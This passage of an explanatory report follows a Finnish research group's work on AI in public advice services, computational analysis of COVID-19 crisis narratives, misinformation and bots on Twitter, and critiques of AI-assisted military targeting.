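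*Institutioning in the design and repair of digital public service* describes a Danish project that started from the help people already get. Researchers worked for two and a half years with public authorities and volunteers at IT helpdesks, who assist people unable to use digital services alone. The researchers note growing criticism of "digital inclusion" for making individuals responsible for problems in the system. Volunteers see one person after another fail to complete the same form, which is good evidence that the form is at fault. In Espoo, the friends and fellow migrants who already advise newcomers could contribute in a similar way.

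It is hard to measure whether any of this changes a service. *Re-evaluating evaluation* (Varanasi, Šerpytytė and Sawhney, 2023) addressed cities' wish to measure the effects of design, and looked for measures based on values because the public sector is so complex. Useful tests would be whether newcomers found the right service sooner, and whether the city dropped or changed any plan because they objected. There is little to report so far on the second test. Bäckström refers to experience of applying AI in Espoo's immigration services, but it is unclear whether the conversational pilot that Sawhney promised reached residents, or how much say migrants had in it.

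### The bill on AI in public advice

In 2026 the consortium had a chance to influence the law. Since May 2023 Finnish authorities have been allowed to give automated advice only if they have checked the content beforehand. Staff can check prepared answers but not ones that a language model has yet to generate, so the rule excludes many kinds of AI. In *Hallituksen esityksen luonnos digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta*, Helin (2026) presented a draft amendment at a public hearing in March, as part of a government programme to remove rules that hinder digitalisation.

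The consortium replied on 9 April with three recommendations:

1. The law should require continuous human oversight of AI as part of the design of a service, and enough training for the people who do it.
2. It should require authorities to hear interest groups and involve them in developing AI services.
3. It should require a risk plan that covers when and how an authority would change its AI supplier and how it would pay for this. Authorities should also have the skills to control and monitor their own systems.

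The third is meant to protect authorities from rising prices and from political decisions in other countries. Bäckström suggested running open-source models on an authority's own computers or a European cloud service. Researchers from Helsinki, Tampere and Vaasa signed the statement, as did Irena Bakić, a project manager at the City of Espoo. Sawhney, who had left Aalto the year before, did not sign it.

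The bill went to Parliament on 4 June as the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026). It comes closest to the first recommendation. Before using automated advice, an authority would have to assess how likely errors are, whom they would affect and whether the service might discriminate. It would then have to monitor the advice, correct serious errors without delay and name the people responsible. The explanatory text calls for adequate resources and skills, but the proposed sections do not mention training. They also do not require authorities to involve residents or have a plan for changing suppliers.

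The consultation did have some effect on the draft, which would have let authorities skip telling clients that they were talking to a machine when this was obvious. After several respondents objected, the government restored the notice in full. It also made the duties more specific, as Espoo and others had asked. The government lists Trust-M among the 75 respondents but does not attribute any change to Trust-M's statement.

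The human oversight in the bill also differs from that in the consortium's own example, where an adviser can read a summary before the client gets it. Nobody reads a chatbot's answer before the client does, and the Finnish Government expects authorities to rely on measurements, technical tools and spot checks. The new rules would not cover tools for staff use, which probably leaves out the software in the counselling meeting. Clients would have the right to contact a person, but not to get an immediate reply from one.

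The two sides also have different plans for the time that AI saves. Bäckström argued that staff could use it to check the AI's work and to see people for whom digital services are unsuitable. A government working group hoped that new technology would help maintain the current level of service despite staff cuts. The same hour cannot be used for both, so if staff cuts take priority, staff will probably do less checking.

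The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards, but it is unclear whether Parliament has voted on it. Chatbots already in use when it takes effect would stay under the old rules until an authority makes more than minor changes to them.

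## What did the group learn from crises?

In an emergency, people have to act before anyone knows all the facts, and the accounts they hear often conflict. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Finnish government stopped travel between the southern region and the rest of the country. *Collaborative Sensemaking in Crisis* (Varanasi, Leinonen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Ministry of Justice later found that the closure violated the constitutional right to free movement, and it ended. Someone who had cancelled a visit to a sick parent had by then heard two conflicting answers from the state, and could find many more on social media.

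People also use these accounts to assign blame, which affects the remedies they accept. Anyone who thinks the health authority is hiding a vaccine's side effects won't trust that authority's leaflet about them. To answer such people, an agency first has to know what they believe.

Reconstructing Crisis Narratives, which Sawhney ran with the health institute THL from December 2020, aimed to help with this. Tiedejatutkimus.fi lists grants of 630,066 euros for Aalto and 587,983 euros for THL, where Tuukka Tammi held the grant. More than 20 researchers and students took part, according to *Tutkittua tietoa kriiseistä* (2025), a review by the project's funder, Suomen Akatemia, of its crisis research. They interviewed health communicators and journalists, read posts closely, and used computers to sort far more posts than they could read. Close reading can show why someone distrusts a vaccine, but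 a few hundred posts give little idea of how common that reason is, and a computer that counts a million posts may mistake a joke for a belief.

### Finding a story in YouTube comments

Paakki, Ghorbanpour and Sawhney (2022) explain one version of the method in a short paper on India, *An Approach to Computational Crisis Narrative Analysis*. They collected comments viewers left under COVID-19 videos on the YouTube channel of NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster. The comments came from January to August 2020, February to August 2021 (when vaccination was the main issue), and November 2021 to February 2022. They chose India partly because trust in news was low there and partly because research had neglected the Global South.

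They started from the work of the linguist William Labov, who divided stories into parts. A storyteller introduces the situation (orientation), describes what went wrong (complication), explains why it matters (evaluation) and says how it ended (resolution). These categories are too abstract for a computer to recognise easily, so the researchers asked what each comment does and inferred its part in the story from that. The comments in this table are invented:

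| What the comment does | Part of the story | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States something | Orientation | "Delhi has opened two new vaccination centres." |
| Asks, accuses or challenges | Complication | "Why did nobody order enough oxygen?" |
| Evaluates or appreciates | Evaluation | "The nurses have done a wonderful job." |
| Requests or proposes | Resolution | "Please let people book by phone." |

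The researchers first labelled 438 comments by hand. The two annotators' agreement was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then tried two classifiers, one of which they trained on the hand-labelled comments. The other needed no labelled examples. It was a language model trained to predict whether one statement follows from another, so it could estimate whether "this is an accusation" follows from a comment.

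The model without examples did better, with an F1 score of 0.61 compared with 0.50. F1 combines precision and recall, and a model with 75% precision and 60% recall would score 0.67. Many labels were therefore wrong, but some mistakes are harmless. For example, if the model labels an accusation as a challenge, the comment still counts as a complication.

Finally, a script sorted the comments into the four groups and marked when each group rose well above its own average. Orientation and resolution peaked in 2020, while complications were much more frequent in the vaccination period. In August 2021, some commenters complained about side effects, expressed mistrust of the authorities or were confused about whom to believe. Commenters were thus proposing solutions before the conflict reached its height, which reverses the order in Labov's theory. No group peaked in the last period, for which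 the researchers wanted more data.

To check the method, the three read 125 comments from nine days in August 2021 and found that 10% did not play the part that their action suggested. For example, a comment that reports falling ill after a vaccination is a statement, so the method counts it as orientation, although a reader would see it as a complication. This error matters more than its frequency suggests, because a health agency would want to find reports of side effects.

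The computer labels and counts, but people chose the categories and have to explain the peaks, which may reflect real events or only NDTV's choice of videos that week. The method also does not identify whom a commenter blames or distinguish between storylines. For example, it treats a comment accusing the government of buying too few vaccines and one accusing it of poisoning people with them as complications. The method can therefore track how much conflict there was, but someone has to read the comments to learn what it was about.

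### Vaccines and misinformation on Finnish Twitter

The Finnish studies were much larger. Ali Unlu of THL worked with Sophie Truong, Sawhney, Tammi and Jonas Sivelä on 1,683,700 tweets about COVID-19 and vaccination, posted between December 2019 and October 2022. Retweets made up 43% of them. For *Long-term assessment of social amplification of risk during COVID-19* (Unlu, Truong and colleagues, 2024), four Finnish-speaking assistants labelled a random 4,150 tweets by whether they contained misinformation and whether they opposed COVID-19 vaccines. The team used these labels to train FinBERT, a Finnish language model from the University of Turku, which labelled the rest. It classed 27.3% of the tweets as misinformation and 26.5% as negative towards vaccines.

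The first figure is uncertain because the assistants' agreement on misinformation was 0.668, barely above the usual minimum of 0.667, even after six rounds of training. They also had to adapt definitions from 2020 as the pandemic changed. A model trained on uncertain labels repeats that uncertainty across the whole collection. The team's own summaries also differ. *Tracing the dynamics of misinformation and vaccine stance in Finland amid COVID-19* (Unlu, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the share as about a third for the same number of tweets.

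Neither figure measures Finnish opinion. The search terms included the Finnish for "poison spike", which opponents of vaccination are much more likely to use than supporters, so the collection probably contains too many of their tweets. The most active tenth of users also posted over 82% of the tweets with misinformation or a negative stance.

Changes over time are better evidence, because the search terms and the model stayed the same. From February to mid-June 2020, users mainly passed on THL's advice, retweeting THL about 35 times a day and mentioning it 13 times. Retweets later fell to about eight a day, while mentions rose to 71 a day after mid-October 2020. The median daily share of these reactions that contained misinformation or a negative stance on vaccines rose from 6.8% before that October to 33.3% afterwards, although most reactions were still neutral.

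THL stopped tweeting at the end of 2022 because others were exploiting its posts to draw attention to misinformation. Unlu and colleagues think leaving may have limited the damage. They also advise health agencies to rebut false claims and warn people about them in advance, which is hard to do on a platform the agency has left. The study doesn't compare THL with an agency that stayed, so it can't show which choice was better.

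It is also hard to tell how misinformation affected people's attitudes. In *Tracing the dynamics*, Unlu and colleagues found a strong correlation between misinformation and negative views of vaccines, and concluded that misinformation increased them. But people who already oppose vaccines may look for claims that support their view. Some of the correlation may also come from the labels, because a tweet calling the vaccine poison would be labelled as both misinformation and a negative view.

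Unlu, Truong and Tammi studied political mistrust with Anna-Leena Lohiniva of THL. Sawhney did not take part. The Communication Initiative's *Exploring Political Mistrust in Pandemic Risk Communication* summarises their analysis of 13,629 Facebook and Twitter posts from 2020 to 2023. Most posts were trusting or neutral towards THL. Mistrust peaked in early 2020 and declined around April, and it was higher on Twitter than on Facebook throughout. The model that detected mistrust was right 80% of the time, so small differences between months or topics may be errors. Many mistrustful users were asking for clearer information about symptoms, tests and vaccines, which the counts of misinformation don't show. An agency could answer these users without treating them as opponents.

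### How much did bots matter?

Unlu and colleagues looked for bots, which are accounts run by programs, using Botometer. This software estimates the probability that an account is automated from over 1,200 features of the account and its recent tweets. They counted an account as a bot if the estimate was at least 0.804, and so classified 13,522 of 60,560 accounts (22%) as bots.

They then gave each bot penalty points for its share of misinformation and anti-vaccine tweets, how much it tweeted about COVID-19, its age, and whether it had been suspended or deleted. They classed the 4,894 bots with more than 0.5 points as malicious. Malicious bots spread a lot of misinformation, but this is expected because misinformation earned points, so their choice of targets is more informative. Of the 100 accounts that mentioned THL most often, 24 were malicious bots, compared with one of the 100 that made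 the most mentions overall. Ordinary bots tended to retweet the same sources as THL's supporters.

Small detection errors could change these counts substantially. Suppose only 5,000 of the accounts were bots, and the software caught all of them but also flagged one human in ten. It would then flag 5,556 people, so more than half of the accounts it identified as bots would belong to humans. A person who opens an account during the pandemic and posts only angry tweets about vaccines could easily be labeled a malicious bot. An agency that relied on the label might then dismiss a real citizen's complaint as an attack.

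Missed bots would have the opposite effect, making people seem responsible for tweets that bots sent. Neither error would change the share of tweets that contain misinformation, because FinBERT labelled the text regardless of who sent it.

The main conclusion is fairly safe because accounts classed as human produced 86% of the retweets and mentions of THL. If some people were mistaken for bots, the true share would be higher, so only a large number of undetected bots could overturn the conclusion. Human accounts also rarely retweeted malicious bots, which accounted for 0.23% of their retweets early in the pandemic and about 3% from June 2021. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that bots had significantly changed the discussion.

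Aalto University's more dramatic announcement, *Malicious social media bots increased significantly during the COVID19 pandemic*, reports that bots sent 22% of the messages, twice the normal share. But in the published data, bots made up 22% of the accounts, so the announcement probably confuses accounts with messages. The announcement also says malicious bots used THL's account to spread disinformation without really targeting THL, while the paper describes targeted attacks. Both describe bots exploiting THL's audience, so this difference may be mostly one of wording.

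A separate Finnish project also supports a cautious reading. Aalto University's *Bots were not very active on Twitter during the Finnish municipal elections* reports that the project found few bots during the 2021 elections, that they had little influence, and that there were technical limits to identifying them.

The tweets end in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One person can now generate a thousand differently worded posts and publish them by hand, and a search for automated accounts would probably miss them. The problem also concerns journalists and fact-checkers, whom the group studies in its project with the University of Helsinki, but it matters more to them whether a claim is true than whether a program posted it.

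### A shared timeline for the next crisis

The project also planned a platform where officials, journalists and the public could make sense of a crisis together. Varanasi and colleagues held four workshops with 16 participants, mainly communication staff from health and regional authorities, along with journalists. The staff said agencies worked separately during the pandemic because they had no shared secure system. They found email too formal for working out together what was going on, and some suggested group chats on secure services such as Signal. They also needed help interpreting other authorities' decisions and press releases.

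In response, the designers built a prototype around a timeline. It showed news and social media above statistics like case numbers, and marked important moments, such as when transport authorities began to require masks. Users could also look up official documents and add shared notes. In the last workshop, participants used the prototype to work through a fictional nuclear meltdown.

To illustrate the benefit of such a platform, the designers imagined a user learning from it that a new Finnair policy and a nurses' strike had caused a rise in infections in Helsinki. But a timeline can show only that the three happened at about the same time, not that the policy or the strike caused the rise. Such a tool makes both real and false connections easy to see, and several agencies looking at the same screen might make the same mistake.

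The group also learned from the workshops that people under pressure go back to the tools they know, so a crisis platform has to be part of their ordinary work before the crisis starts. The designers therefore suggested regular exercises in interpreting information, and a television programme in which experts and citizens would discuss crisis data much as pundits analyse a football match.

In 2023 Varanasi and colleagues called all of this conceptual and acknowledged that they had not considered privacy or national security in depth. Suomen Akatemia mentions a pilot evaluation with THL, which may have been the nuclear exercise. It is unclear whether anyone developed the platform further, and there is no sign that an authority used it in a real emergency.

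### From the pandemic to war

Sawhney's interest in crises later turned to war, which he knew from making films in Gaza and Guatemala. On 23 October 2024, he and others held Contestations.AI, a symposium on AI, human rights and warfare, at the Train Factory in Helsinki. More than 500 people attended or watched online, according to HIIT's *Contestations.AI*.

The programme included researchers from several fields. The computer scientist Ingmar Weber joined a panel on big data and autonomous weapons (I2SC, *Contestations.ai*, 2024). Christian Heck spoke on the same panel (KHM, *Critical perspectives on AI, Big Data and Autonomous Weapons*). Another panel discussed technology and colonialism in the Middle East (Tampere University, *Contestations.AI*).

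The organisers argued that armed forces increasingly use AI for surveillance, targeting and drones, while misinformation spreads on social media during wars. They pointed out that groups such as Forensic Architecture, Airwars and Bellingcat use similar technology to investigate human rights violations. A ban on the underlying techniques would therefore also hinder these investigators. Unlike armies, which usually keep their target lists secret, investigators can publish their evidence for others to check.

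Later discussions were closer to campaigning. TU Delft's agenda for a further workshop on AI in warfare included the question of whether the Global AI Policy Research Network, which Sawhney co-founded, should join the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It also included a proposal for another Contestations.AI symposium in 2026, but it is unclear whether the symposium took place.

At Uniarts Helsinki, Sawhney has begun planning a documentary called *Where's Daddy?*, after one of the targeting systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. He told Uniarts Helsinki that this system and two others, Lavender and Gospel, increase the speed and scale of casualties and obscure the human stories behind them. The film will be partly fictional and will focus on fathers and sons, who he thinks are neglected in discussions of war.

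The best-known claims about these systems come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. Abraham reported that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a targeted man entered his family's home. The magazine had earlier reported that Gospel recommended buildings to attack. One of the six officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

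The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

The two sides disagree partly about what to call the software. A database can officially be a tool for analysts and still determine most of the decisions, if the analysts approve its suggestions within seconds. This would be a far more serious case of the careless checking that Bäckström warned of in public services. Sawhney's film could convey what an attack does to a family, but settling this question would require the military's own records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one.
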